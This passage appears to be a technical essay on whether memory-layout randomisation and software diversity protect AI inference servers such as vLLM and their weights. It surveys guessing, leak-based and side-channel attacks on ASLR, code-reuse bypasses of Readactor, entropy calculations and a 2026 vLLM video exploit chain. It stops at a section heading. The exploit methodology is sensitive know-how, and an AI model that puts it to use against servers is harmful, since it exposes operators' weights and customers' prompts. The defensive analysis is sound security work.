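# Software diversity and memory-layout randomisation as defences for model weights and inference servers

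## How served model weights can be attacked, and what randomisation changes

Software diversity techniques protect programs by giving each copy or each run a different internal form without changing its behaviour. The best known is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's code and data at random memory addresses each time the program starts. An attacker usually needs to know a program's internal form to exploit a programming error in it, and without diversity, everyone who downloads the same release gets the same form. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), in *SoK: Automated Software Diversity*, call this sameness a monoculture, in which one exploit works against every installation.

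Many operators run AI models on the same few open-source inference servers. An inference server loads a model's weights, takes requests and returns the model's output; vLLM and NVIDIA Triton are examples. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker may instead seek other users' prompts or the model's architecture (the number, kind and size of its layers). How much randomising the memory layout helps depends on where the server stores each of these and how the attacker reaches it.

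### The path of a request

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides the server into several processes. A request first reaches the API server process, which handles the web traffic, cuts the text into tokens (the word fragments a language model works on) and loads any images or video that came with it. The result goes over a socket to the engine core. This process schedules the requests and manages the memory for the prompt cache, the stored intermediate results of earlier prompts that the server reuses when a new prompt begins the same way. The engine core passes the work on to the GPU workers, one for each graphics processor, and it is these that load the weights and run the model. A machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

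Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what a worker does in the August 2025 code. When a worker starts, it builds the model, loads the weights and works out how much GPU memory remains for the prompt cache. At each step after that, it copies the inputs from CPU memory to GPU memory, runs the model once and samples the next token. The worker relies on NVIDIA's CUDA library, the driver in the operating system's kernel, and firmware on small controllers inside the GPU.

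Most of vLLM's own code is Python, which is memory-safe, so indexing past the end of a list raises an error instead of accessing adjacent memory. But the code relies on compiled libraries for heavy computation, and these are largely written in C and C++, where the programmer must check bounds. *Automated Software Diversity* (Larsen, Brunthaler and colleagues, 2015) describes the same pattern across computing generally, with modern languages on top and low-level ones in the support libraries, operating system and firmware underneath.

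| Part of the server | What it handles | Language | What an intruder could read there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web interface and tokeniser | Requests and replies | Python, some compiled code | Prompts and replies |
| Media decoders and tensor loaders | Images, video and arrays of numbers from users | Mostly C and C++ | The same, where they run inside the API server process |
| Engine core | Scheduling, prompt-cache bookkeeping | Python | Token sequences of current requests |
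| GPU worker and its libraries | Loading and running the model | Python over C++ and CUDA | Weights and prompt cache |
| GPU driver and firmware | Commands and transfers to the GPU | Low-level languages, much of it closed source | Potentially everything on the GPU |

The weights are held in readable form in GPU memory for as long as the server runs, and in CPU memory while a worker loads them. They are also stored in a file on disk. The operator may encrypt this file, but the worker must be able to open it.

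The process that parses hostile input is separate from the one that holds the weights, which is some help to the defender. A large model's weights are also split across GPUs. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes, or some 50 gigabytes on each of 16 GPUs. An intruder in one worker would find a sixteenth of the weights there. It would be a mistake to rely on this separation, though. vLLM's stated reasons for splitting the processes are separation of concerns and throughput, and if the processes run under one user account, as they commonly do, an intruder in the API server may be able to open the weights file on disk.

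Hardware protection also leaves a readable copy of the weights in memory. Confidential computing is a set of processor features that shield a virtual machine from the owner of the computer it runs on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 GPU does this. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and data travels to the GPU encrypted, but code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory before anything can run. There the H100 relies on access control, blocking outside access to a protected region that can cover around 90% of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode for the newer Blackwell GPUs that also encrypts traffic between the GPU and external video memory. NVIDIA says its technology protects proprietary weights during active inference, and it is meant to do so against a dishonest cloud administrator.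 But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the inference server acts from inside the protected machine, with whatever access the worker has.

### Corrupt, locate, redirect

A memory-corruption bug lets input overwrite memory outside the area meant for it, which can change other data or what the program does next. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) divides an attack using such a bug into six steps, which can be reduced to three here.

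The attacker first corrupts memory. A program stores memory addresses as pointers, and a bookkeeping error can leave a pointer aimed past the end of its object or at an object the program has already released. When the program writes through that pointer, it overwrites whatever is there. A standard example is an image decoder that trusts a wrong size in a file's header. If the overwritten data includes another pointer, the attacker gains another write, often a better-aimed one.

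Next, the attacker has to locate a target. If the overwritten value is a code pointer, an address the program will later jump to, the attacker must replace it with a useful address. If every copy of the program uses the same layout, the attacker can easily find that address by installing the same release and looking it up.

Finally, the program uses the corrupted pointer, and execution jumps to code the attacker chose. In older attacks, the attacker had injected that code. Processors can now prevent this by marking data memory as non-executable, so attackers turned to code reuse, which chains together pieces of the program's own code. Szekeres and colleagues see no policy that could stop such an attack at this last step, since a program must be able to run its own valid code.

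ASLR obstructs the second step. The bug still corrupts memory, but the attacker no longer knows which address to write, and a wrong one usually crashes the process. ASLR only works if every memory region moves, because a single library at a fixed address may contain all the code an attacker needs.

ASLR is also coarse because it shifts a whole library as a block. The distances inside the block stay the same, so one disclosed address reveals all the others in it. Other forms of software diversity also change what is inside the library. Larsen and colleagues list transformations at every scale, including swapping one instruction for an equivalent one, inserting code that does nothing, and reordering the functions in a library. These make the second step harder, and to some extent the third, because a fragment the attacker meant to reuse may no longer exist in the expected form. Some transformations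 run when the program loads, so all users can still download the same file. Others need a separate build for each customer, which takes computing time and complicates distribution. Szekeres and colleagues point out that an attacker sometimes needs only one fragment or one function, in which case even fine-grained diversity in the rest of the code makes little difference.

Attackers usually get around these defences with an information leak, a flaw that discloses memory contents or addresses. A memory error can cause such a leak. If an attacker corrupts a pointer and the program outputs the data it reads through that pointer, the output reveals part of the program's memory. A leak may also be the attacker's goal, since one in the API server could expose prompts directly. It would be unlikely to expose weights, because that process does not normally hold them, but it could reveal the addresses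 needed for a second attack that does reach them.

Some attacks skip the third step. In a data-only attack, the program runs its normal code on a value the attacker has falsified, such as a flag that marks the user as an administrator. ASLR may still make the value harder to find, but not if it lies at a fixed distance from the overflow. Data space randomisation comes closest to a randomised defence against these attacks. It stores each variable under a random mask and removes the mask on use. Szekeres and colleagues report that it slows programs by an average of 15% on the CPU. It looks unattractive for weights, because an ordinary dense model reads all of them from GPU memory to produce a token and would have to unmask every one each time.

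Some isolation failures can be triggered without guessing a memory address, so a random memory layout gives no evident protection against them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that sends inference servers many concurrent requests. Eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server, found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed ten. Seven of the 15, all confirmed, involved corrupted state and broken isolation, which typically cause one request to contaminate another's output. Valid requests were enough to trigger such failures.

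### Probabilistic and enforced defences

Randomisation leaves the bug exploitable but makes an attack's success depend on chance. The alternative is to block the behaviour the attack depends on. Bounds checks compare each memory access with the limits of the object it belongs to. Memory-safe languages such as Python and Rust have these checks built in. Control-flow integrity does not prevent memory corruption, but it checks before an indirect jump or a return that the program's source code allows the destination.

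Szekeres and colleagues compare the two kinds of defence by the attacks they miss. A probabilistic defence always leaves the attacker some chance of success, while an enforced one may leave none, depending on the rule it enforces. Practical control-flow integrity accepts a set of destinations for each jump, not just the correct one, and does not stop data-only attacks. Complete memory safety stops every attack described above that starts from a memory error.

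The drawback of enforcement has been that it slows programs down. In the figures Szekeres and colleagues collected, full memory safety slowed existing C programs by 116% on average, one kind of bounds checking by 67%, and control-flow integrity by 16%. Ordinary ASLR caused no measurable slowdown. They observed that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% were rarely widely adopted, which largely explains why randomisation spread and bounds checks did not. These numbers are from 2013 and from benchmarks that keep the CPU busy. An inference server spends much of its time waiting for the GPU, so a media decoder running at half speed might slow the service by far less than half. The case for enforcement could well be stronger here than the figures imply, at least for the components that parse untrusted files.

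Compatibility is the other obstacle. Many enforcement schemes need every library in the process to go through the same compiler, which makes them hard to apply to a Python server that loads dozens of precompiled libraries. Szekeres and colleagues called it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in a safe language, but rewriting one image decoder is much easier.

Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* also describes a hybrid approach, which runs several variants of a program side by side, built to behave identically on harmless input and differently on malicious input. A divergence reveals the attack, so an attacker would have to compromise all the variants at once. Duplicating the GPU workers this way would be expensive, but duplicating the decoders would cost much less.

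### The arithmetic of guessing

An attacker without a leak has to guess the layout. Entropy measures how hard that is. A layout with b bits of entropy is one of N = 2^b equally likely layouts. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) gives the expected number of tries in two cases.

In the first case, the layout stays fixed throughout the attack. The attacker tries each of the N possible layouts at most once, so the right one is equally likely to turn up on any try from the first to the Nth. The average number of tries is therefore (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

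In the second case the program draws a new layout before every try. The attacker learns nothing from earlier failures, so each try succeeds with probability 1/N and the average number of tries is N. No schedule of re-randomisation (changing the layout again, after a crash or while the program runs) can do better against pure guessing, because a second redraw between two guesses doesn't change the next guess's chance of success. The average is 2N/(N + 1) times that of the first case, just under double, so re-randomisation alone is worth about one bit of entropy.

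Shacham and colleagues faced 16 bits of entropy on a 32-bit system, so b = 16 and N = 65,536. The average number of tries is 32,768.5 for the fixed layout and 65,536 for the redrawn one. Their test attack on a web server with a fixed layout took 216 seconds on average, which is about 150 tries a second. At that speed, larger values of b give the following times.

| Entropy | Layouts | Average time, fixed layout | Average time, redrawn layout |
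|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 28 bits | about 268 million | 10 days | 20 days |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 115 years | 230 years |

Reading down a column shows what matters. Twelve more bits multiply the work by 4,096, while redrawing the layout multiplies it by two.

The averages slightly overstate the benefit of re-randomisation, because it doubles the expected number of tries only when the attacker keeps guessing until one succeeds. An attacker with many targets may settle for a 1% chance against each. That takes N/100 tries against a fixed layout and practically the same number against a redrawn one, because so few tries would include hardly any repeated guesses anyway.

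Whether an attacker faces the same memory layout after a crash depends on how the server replaces the crashed helper process. A replacement that the operating system copies from a running parent inherits the parent's layout, whereas one started afresh gets a new layout.

The time an attacker needs to guess a memory layout depends as much on how quickly the server restarts after a failed guess as on the layout's entropy. A GPU worker restarts slowly because it has to reload its share of the weights. If a restart takes a minute (an assumed figure) and each one draws a new layout, guessing 16 bits takes about 45 days on average. An API server process loads no weights, so it could restart far sooner. Operators can also slow the attacker by shutting the service down after repeated crashes. Shacham and colleagues were sceptical of this because a limit of ten crashes a minute still allows nine guesses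 a minute, and a strict limit lets anyone take the service offline. Their objection holds for 16 bits, since nine guesses a minute find a fixed layout in two and a half days on average. With 28 bits, the same search takes about 28 years.

A leak that discloses k of the b random bits leaves 2^(b−k) layouts to try, and a leak of the full address leaves only one. Re-randomisation helps more here than the one bit it otherwise adds, because changing the layout between the leak and the attack makes the leaked address out of date. An attacker who can obtain the address and use it within one connection may leave no time for that change.

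### Three kinds of side channel

A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs rather than through its output, and an attacker can use one without corrupting anything. For model servers, it is useful to sort side channels by what the attacker observes, because randomisation affects each kind very differently.

An address-dependent channel shows which memory location a program touches. A spy program on the same machine can fill a shared cache, let the victim run, and then time its own accesses to see which parts of the cache the victim displaced. Wherever the input decides the location, this can reveal the input. A language model looks up each token in a table at the position given by the token's number, so the pattern of lookups may betray the prompt. The sequence and size of memory accesses may likewise betray the architecture. The weights are much safer from this kind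 of spying. In a dense model the server reads all of them for every token, whatever their values, so the pattern of addresses is the same for good weights and for random ones. (A model that skips weights equal to zero would be an exception, as the gaps would show where the zeros are.)

Randomisation can help here because an observed location means less if locations move, but it has to keep moving them. A table that stays in one random place still produces a repeatable pattern, which the attacker can learn by sending known prompts. In a 2014 survey, Larsen and colleagues noted that researchers had tried diversity against most of the kinds of attack it covered, but not against information leaks and side channels.

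A value-dependent channel leaks information about the number the processor is working on. The power a circuit draws and the radiation it gives off vary slightly with the bits it switches. This is the kind of channel that could reveal the weights themselves, and in principle prompts and architecture too. ASLR does not help, since a weight has the same value at any address. Randomising the order of the calculations is more promising, because an attacker typically has to average many recordings of the same operation, which is harder when that operation keeps moving in the sequence.

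Service-level channels leak information through the timing and size of replies. The attacker may be an ordinary customer or someone who watches encrypted traffic on the network. One source is the prompt cache, which vLLM enables by default. A prompt whose beginning is already cached gets its first token sooner, so a customer can infer from a fast reply that another customer has sent the same text. Streamed replies are another source, because the size and timing of the packets reflect the tokens inside. These channels mainly expose prompts and replies. Timing may also give hints about a model's size, but the individual weights are barely exposed. Randomising the memory layout does not change these signals, because the time saved by a cache hit does not depend on where the cache is in memory. Changing the service itself does help. For example, vLLM accepts a "cache salt", a value included in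 the cache's index so that only requests with the same salt can share entries.

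## Web servers and browsers: random layouts guessed, read and inferred

Researchers have tested random memory layouts mostly on web servers and browsers. Like inference servers, these programs take input from strangers and rely on large amounts of C and C++ code. Attackers have found the layout by guessing it, reading it out of memory and inferring it from the processor's behaviour. Each method prompted new defences, most of which also had weaknesses.

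### Guessing

The attack by Shacham and colleagues took 216 seconds on average against Apache 1.3.29 on 32-bit Linux. That release had no known buffer overflow, so they added one, modelled on a flaw in an Oracle module for Apache. Apache's main process keeps a pool of child processes that handle requests. A wrong guess crashed one child, and the main process replaced it with a copy of itself, which had the same memory layout. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the position of the standard C library.

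The search took between 29 and 810 seconds across ten runs, so the average is only a rough figure. The time also depended on Apache's default limit of 150 simultaneous child processes, and the search would have taken longer on a server that handled fewer requests at once. The attack needed little traffic, sending an average of 6.4 megabytes at about 200 bytes a guess.

Shacham and colleagues considered two ways to add entropy. A compiler could place the functions inside each library in random order, which would add another 10 to 12 bits. But programs on one machine share their libraries, so compromising any one program would reveal the order. They thought 64-bit processors were more promising because these leave at least 40 address bits to randomise. They argued that nobody could make enough guesses to find the right addresses without being noticed.

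Ten years later, *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) described an attack that took over 64-bit servers in fewer than 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes. The targets were the nginx web server, the MySQL database with the yaSSL encryption library, and a toy server written by a colleague. The attack worked without a copy of the program and despite ASLR, non-executable data memory and stack canaries, which are random values placed beside return addresses to reveal an overflow. According to Adrian Colyer's blog summary (2016), the nginx attack took 2,401 requests and less than a minute.

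The attack guesses a stored address one byte at a time, which is how it succeeds with four thousand guesses, far too few to search 28 bits, let alone 40. Each try uses the overflow to replace one byte, and the attacker then only needs to see whether the process crashed. A byte has 256 possible values, so an eight-byte address takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. The number of random bits hardly matters, because each random byte adds at most 256 tries instead of multiplying the total by 256.

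Re-randomisation helps far more against byte-by-byte guessing than against guessing the whole layout at once, where it adds only a single bit. If every crash leads to a new layout, one wrong byte makes all the bytes found so far useless, and the attacker has to guess everything at once. With 28 random bits, that raises the number of tries from at most about two thousand to about 268 million.

Blind probing needs a server that replaces crashed processes with copies. *Security Risks in Asynchronous Web Servers* describes the usual design for web servers, in which a parent process copies itself to create long-running workers that each serve many clients. Inference servers may or may not create processes by copying. vLLM, for example, is mostly written in Python, which can create a helper process by copying the parent ("fork") or by launching a new interpreter ("spawn").

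The attacker benefits only if a surviving parent process creates the replacement worker, so the method used at first start-up does not determine the risk by itself. If one crash brings down the whole server and an outside supervisor restarts it, every guess faces a new layout under either method. Operators should therefore check what happens after a crash. Starting each replacement afresh seems to add little overhead for a GPU worker, which has to reload its weights anyway.

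### Reading

An attacker who can read the program's memory does not need to guess its layout. Fine-grained diversity, which also rearranges the code inside each library, was meant to limit what one leaked address reveals to the location of the code immediately around it.

Kevin Snow and colleagues showed in 2013 that one leaked code address can be enough to attack a program with a randomised layout. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains how their attack, just-in-time code reuse, works. The attacker reads the entire 4-kilobyte page of memory around the address and translates the bytes back into instructions. Calls and jumps in that code lead to other pages, which the attacker reads in the same way. After collecting enough fragments of code, the attacker assembles them into a chain made for this particular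 copy of the program. Snow's team demonstrated the attack on Internet Explorer, where a script in a web page could do the reading and assembling.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how quickly this works on up to 20 applications, including nginx and Firefox. Starting from one leaked address, the attacker needed 2.2 to 5.8 seconds to gather fragments for every basic type of operation. The choice of starting address affected the speed but not what the attacker found. Randomising individual instructions, a very fine form of diversity, still made up to 90% of the fragments unavailable, and the rest no longer covered every type of operation.

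An inference server is harder for this attacker to exploit than a browser, because customers normally send prompts and files, not scripts that run inside the process. Each read would need a separate network request, through a flaw that discloses memory repeatedly without causing a crash. This makes the attack slower and easier to notice, but a slow attack can still succeed if the server runs for weeks with the same layout.

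### Hiding the code

Just-in-time code-reuse attacks depend on reading code, so researchers tried to make code unreadable. Readactor, which Stephen Crane and colleagues presented in 2015, uses the processor's virtualisation features to make code execute-only, meaning that the processor can run it but the program cannot read it.

This leaves the code pointers in data memory, which would still reveal where functions are. Earlier systems such as XnR and HideM had this weakness. Readactor replaces each pointer with the address of a trampoline, a jump instruction in execute-only memory that leads to the real function. It randomises the positions of trampolines and functions separately, so a trampoline's address doesn't reveal the function's location. *Making Code Re-randomization Practical with MARDU* (Jelesnianski, Yom and colleagues, 2019) lists an average slowdown of 8.4% for Readactor and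 its successor Readactor++, and 25% in the worst case.

In *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse* (2017), Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues defeated Readactor, which several of them, including Crane, had built. They did this without learning the address of any function. Their attack works because a program has to read its own pointers to use them, so the trampoline addresses must stay readable.

The attacker runs an unprotected copy of the same program and notes where it stores each function pointer. Then the attacker reads the same places in the protected server. The addresses there are different, but each leads to the same function as in the copy, so the attacker can tell which one leads to, for example, the function that opens files. Writing that address over another pointer makes the server call the function. Because the attack reuses whole functions, it works however thoroughly a compiler has rearranged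 the instructions inside them.

Rudd and colleagues built two such exploits against nginx 1.9.4, in a common configuration that uses threads for file access, and one against Apache. All three took control of servers running the full version of Readactor. The pointers they needed appear in memory only briefly, so the hard part was reading it at the right moment. They solved this by halting one thread of the server while another disclosed the halted thread's memory, and on average they found the function they wanted after fewer than 50 halts. Halting was convenient but not necessary. Of 2,500 snapshots of a running nginx taken over ten seconds, about 12 caught the right moment, and they could identify these without false matches.

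The attack assumes a flaw that lets the attacker read and write memory freely, a strong assumption that Readactor's designers also made. On an inference server, an attacker with that much access to the API server process could read customers' prompts without reusing code. To steal weights held in GPU memory, however, the attacker would have to make the worker copy them back to CPU memory and send them out, and control over the worker's code would be very useful for that.

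Execute-only memory also leaves code exposed to disk drives, network cards and GPUs, which can access memory directly and bypass the page permissions that restrict the processor. In one nginx exploit, Rudd and colleagues used a direct disk transfer to copy hidden code into a web page, which they then downloaded. Ten of the 16 web servers and databases they examined kept file settings in memory where an attacker could change them to request such transfers. Rudd and colleagues did not test GPU transfers, but inference servers make these constantly, so the gap matters more for them than for most programs, and an execute-only scheme would have to account for it.

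Rudd and colleagues reviewed ten defences and thought only one, TASR, could stop every kind of remote leak they considered. They also looked at repairing the trampolines by attaching a cryptographic check to each pointer, which would fail if an attacker copied the pointer to another place. An existing system with such checks slowed programs by 52% on average, though a design that covered fewer pointers might slow them less. They preferred enforcing rules on what the program may do over adding more randomisation.

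The performance overheads partly support them. Readactor's 8.4% is not far from the 16% that Szekeres and colleagues found for control-flow integrity, though the comparison is loose because the figures come from different tests. Still, randomisation that hides its own layout has lost much of the speed advantage that made ASLR popular.

### Moving the code while the program runs

TASR is one of several systems designed to make leaked information out of date rather than prevent leaks. Jelesnianski and colleagues compared several of these systems with their own, MARDU.

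| System | When the code moves | Average slowdown | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readactor and Readactor++ | Never after loading | 8.4% | 25% |
| TASR | When the program reads input after sending output | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| ReRanz | After the program has sent out a set amount of data | 5.3% | 14.4% |
| Shuffler | Every 50 milliseconds | 14.9% | 40% |
| CodeArmor | At a set interval, as short as 55 microseconds | 3.2% | 55% |
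| MARDU | When an attacker triggers an alarm by trying to read code | 5.5% | 18.3% |

TASR's figure understates its slowdown because its developers compared it with a slower build of each program. Jelesnianski and colleagues cite two later papers that put the slowdown at 30–50% compared with ordinary optimised code.

Ahmed and colleagues estimated how often code has to move to defeat just-in-time code reuse. The longest safe interval was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the application. Shuffler moves the code 30 times as often as the 1.5-second limit requires. These limits apply only to the attack Ahmed and colleagues measured, and a faster attack would shorten them. Jelesnianski and colleagues object to fixed intervals because an attacker who finishes within the interval never faces a new layout.

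Defending against blind probing requires changing the layout on a different schedule. RuntimeASLR, another system in the comparison, gives each process a new layout when its parent creates it by copying itself. A web server can then keep its usual design without giving every replacement worker the same addresses.

The faster systems do little against address-oblivious code reuse. After moving the code, TASR updates every pointer in memory, which is slow but makes a stolen pointer useless. Shuffler and ReRanz leave the pointers unchanged and update a table that links them to the code, so a pointer the attacker copied before the move still leads to the same function afterwards. MARDU has a similar weakness. Jelesnianski and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still reuse entire functions, and leave preventing this to further research.

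Most of these systems also use extra processing or memory that the slowdown figures don't include. Many run extra threads or processes to prepare the next layout, and most prevent processes from sharing one copy of a library in memory. On a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of weights, the extra memory for code would hardly matter. The background work might matter more if it delays the processes that keep the GPUs busy.

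### Inferring the layout from the processor

An attacker who can run code on the same machine may be able to find the layout without reading the victim's memory or crashing anything. *Oreo* (Song, Zhang and Yan, 2024) describes several ways to do this.

An attacker can infer a random layout by trying addresses and timing the processor's response. The processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache, so a second access to an address in use is faster than one to an empty address. Accessing an empty address would normally crash the program, so the attacker uses prefetch instructions, which fail silently, or makes the processor perform the access speculatively, that is, ahead of time and based on a prediction it may later discard.

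The attacker can also let the victim run and watch how its addresses affect shared caches. Some of these attacks recover all the random bits, and adding more bits does not slow them down. Finally, Spectre-type attacks use speculative execution to load a pointer and leak its value through a cache.

VUSec (2020), a research group in Amsterdam, combined speculative probing with a memory-corruption flaw in an attack called BlindSide. In demonstrations, the group broke the Linux kernel's ASLR, stole the administrator's password hash despite other randomisation schemes, and copied the kernel's code out of execute-only memory. Wrong guesses cause no crashes because the probing is speculative, so an operator who counts crashes would not notice the probing.

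The kernel's layout has little entropy even before an attacker uses a side channel. Nikolaev, Stone and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adelie* that the instruction format on common server processors confines Linux kernel code to a range of 2 gigabytes. Song and colleagues count 9 bits of entropy (512 possible positions) for the kernel's own code and 10 bits (1,024 positions) for its modules, which include most drivers. Ordinary programs have 28 bits.

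Song and colleagues quote a 2022 account of a Linux exploit that describes kernel ASLR as "comprehensively compromised on x86 against local attackers" and likely to stay that way indefinitely. Song and colleagues also thought manufacturers were unlikely to deliver processors with complete fixes soon. For servers in use in 2025 and 2026, it is prudent to assume that anyone who can run code on the machine can locate the kernel. Kernel ASLR may still obstruct an attacker who can only send requests.

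Local attackers in this sense include another tenant on a shared machine and an intruder who has taken over the API server process, but not a customer who only sends prompts. The intruder would have good reason to attack the kernel next, because the kernel controls access to the GPU and to the memory of every other process.

Adelie, a system proposed by Nikolaev and colleagues, would make the Linux kernel harder to locate or attack. It lets Linux place modules anywhere in the 64-bit address range and keeps moving drivers while they run. It slowed their test workloads by less than 2%. They left the core of the kernel in place because moving it would have taken enormous effort and drivers are more likely to contain flaws. A GPU driver would be an obvious candidate, but Adelie converts drivers when they are compiled, so the vendor would have to convert any closed-source driver.

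Oreo, a design by Song and colleagues, changes the processor as well as the kernel. It removes some of the random bits from an address before the caches and the translation hardware use it. Two addresses that differ only in those bits then leave identical traces, even if one is in use and the other is empty. The processor checks the removed bits only when it makes an instruction's result final, and a wrong value then causes an ordinary error. An attacker can still guess the bits, but a wrong guess again risks a crash.

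Song and colleagues built Oreo in a processor simulator with a modified Linux 6.6. It slowed standard benchmarks by 0.11% on average. A prefetch attack that found the kernel on the unmodified simulated processor could not distinguish addresses on Oreo. The prototype hides 8 bits for the kernel and 5 for ordinary programs, so an attacker who learns everything else faces 256 or 32 possibilities. That could be enough in the kernel, where a wrong guess may crash the whole machine, but it would do little to protect a worker process that restarts with the same layout after every crash.

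Oreo also does not hide the order of functions within a library, and it leaves Spectre-type leaks of pointer values to other defences. An attacker can run code speculatively without knowing the hidden bits. To avoid making such attacks easier, Song and colleagues had to add new random bits for Oreo to hide. Its most important limit is that it requires new hardware, so existing servers could not get it through a software update.

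### A thousand different copies of the same weights

The experiments so far concern one server at a time. Diversity across a fleet is also meant to break up the monoculture that lets one exploit work on every server.

*Security through Diversity* (Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz, 2014) presents a compiler that makes copies of a program differ by inserting instructions that do nothing at random places, which shifts all the code after them. Inserting fewer where the program spends most of its time cut the slowdown from 5% to about 1%. The slower version left some code fragments in their original places, as few as 0.05% in the best case, and the faster version left up to 30% more fragments in place than the slower one. Two published tools were used to generate attacks on an original program, and none of those attacks worked on a diversified copy.

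Preparing most of the work in advance cut the time to build a copy of Firefox 17 from 101 minutes to 25. At that rate, building 1,000 copies of a program of similar size would take about 417 hours of machine time, which an operator could spread over many machines. The operator would have to repeat this for each new release.

Diversifying replicas has limited benefit for model weights because every replica holds the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only one. If an operator runs 1,000 independently diversified replicas and an attack succeeds against each with probability 0.001 (both figures are illustrative), the probability that all of them withstand it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one is breached is therefore about 63%. To bring that below 1%, the operator would have to reduce the risk for each replica to about 1 in 100,000.

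This is still better than 1,000 identical replicas, which a working exploit would certainly defeat. Diversity protects customers' prompts much more, though. In this example, the attacker compromises one replica on average and exposes only the prompts it handles, whereas an exploit that worked on every replica could expose all of them.

Shacham and colleagues noted that spreading requests over many servers slows their guessing attack only by a factor of two, but a larger fleet can also answer more guesses per second. With 28 bits of entropy, an attacker would need 20 days on average to compromise one server that accepts 150 guesses a second and changes its layout after each. If 1,000 such servers each accept guesses at that speed, the attacker would compromise the first after about half an hour.

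Both calculations assume that the attacker has no information leak. With a reliable leak, the attacker can read each replica's layout and adapt the exploit to it. Successful attacks on different replicas are then no longer independent events, and the differences between replicas add only a little work for each one.

### Running the copies side by side

In a diversified fleet, an attacker can steal the weights by compromising any one copy. N-variant execution, the hybrid defence that runs variants side by side, releases a reply only if a monitor finds that the variants agree. If an attack compromises each of two variants independently with probability 0.001, it compromises both with probability 0.000001. Across 1,000 such pairs, the chance that at least one pair is compromised is about 0.1%, compared with 63% for 1,000 single replicas.

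Deliberately chosen differences between the variants can protect better than random ones. If the two variants use address ranges that don't overlap, no address is valid in both. An attack that supplies an address, such as that of a function or trampoline, will therefore fail in at least one variant, and the monitor will detect it. This protection doesn't depend on keeping the layout secret, so it still works after an information leak.

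Running two variants takes roughly double the processor time and memory, which for the GPU workers would mean twice as many GPUs and a second full set of weights. Each reply also has to wait for the slower variant. The monitor has to avoid false alarms, because two copies of a language model may choose different tokens due to random sampling or slight differences in rounding. Image decoders avoid this problem, since they should always produce the same pixels from the same file.

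The monitor must be secure, because every request and reply passes through it. It would also miss attacks that affect all variants in the same way. If a flaw lets a customer falsify a permission setting without using a memory address, both variants may accept the change. Both variants would also return the same reply if a flaw disclosed another customer's prompt, because they hold the same text.

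## The vLLM video flaw of 2026: one leaked address

On 2 February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-22778) that let strangers run commands on some inference servers by sending them a video. Like many of the web-server attacks, the attack combined an information leak with a memory-corruption bug, and the leak removed almost all of ASLR's protection.

### The leak and the overflow

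vLLM leaked the address in an ordinary error message. It opens customers' images with PIL, a Python imaging library. If PIL cannot recognise a file, it raises an error whose text includes the memory address of the object holding the file, and vLLM returned this text to the client. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, places the address on the heap, the part of memory where a program stores data it creates while running. Memory-safe Python code disclosed the address while working as designed, so this step involved no memory error.

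The overflow was in a video decoder written in C. vLLM decodes video with OpenCV, an image-processing library that includes its own copy of the FFmpeg video software. *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, an analysis by the software-security company OX Security, traces the bug to FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames. The decoder keeps brightness and colour in buffers of different sizes. It let the file specify which data went in which buffer and did not check that the data would fit. A malicious file could therefore overwrite neighbouring memory, including a pointer to a function.

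To exploit this, the attacker had to replace the pointer with the address of a useful function in the standard C library. The leaked heap address helped because its distance from the library varied very little between server starts.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the flaw affects only deployments that serve a video model on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 to just before 0.14.1. vLLM requires no authentication by default, so anyone who could reach such a server could attack it. Setting an API key did not prevent this, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key.

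### From four billion layouts to eight

vLLM's developers say in their advisory that the search takes about 4 billion guesses without the leak and about 8 guesses with it. Four billion is roughly 2^32 and eight is 2^3, so the leak removed 29 of the 32 bits of uncertainty. The guessing formulas for fixed and redrawn layouts give the following averages.

| | Bits left | Average tries, fixed layout | Average tries, redrawn layout |
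|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leak | 32 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.3 billion |
| With the leak | 3 | 4.5 | 8 |

These figures come from the developers, and NVD and later advisories repeat them without independent measurement. The starting figure may be a little high, since Song and colleagues count 28 bits for ordinary programs. On that count the leak removed 25 bits, but the attacker would be left with about eight possibilities either way.

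Re-randomising the layout after a crash hardly helps against this flaw. A wrong guess would probably crash the API server, but if it restarted with a new layout, the attacker could send another invalid image and read the new address. If a restart takes a minute (an assumed figure), eight tries take eight minutes, while the same search without the leak would take about 8,000 years.

Limiting the number of crashes also becomes much less effective. If the operator shuts the service down after three crashes and each restart draws a new layout, an attacker with the leak still succeeds with probability 1 − (7/8)^3, or about 33%, compared with less than one in a billion without it. An attacker with a long list of vulnerable servers might not bother to repeat a failed guess, because a single try at each would break into one in eight.

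All of this assumes that the rest of the exploit works every time. A real attack could well need more tries, because the overflow also has to reach a useful pointer, and that depends on what lies beside the buffer. Orca Security, a cloud-security company, wrote that the leak turned a probabilistic attack into a deterministic one. That is a slight overstatement because three bits of randomness remain, but an operator could hardly rely on them.

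### What the attacker could reach

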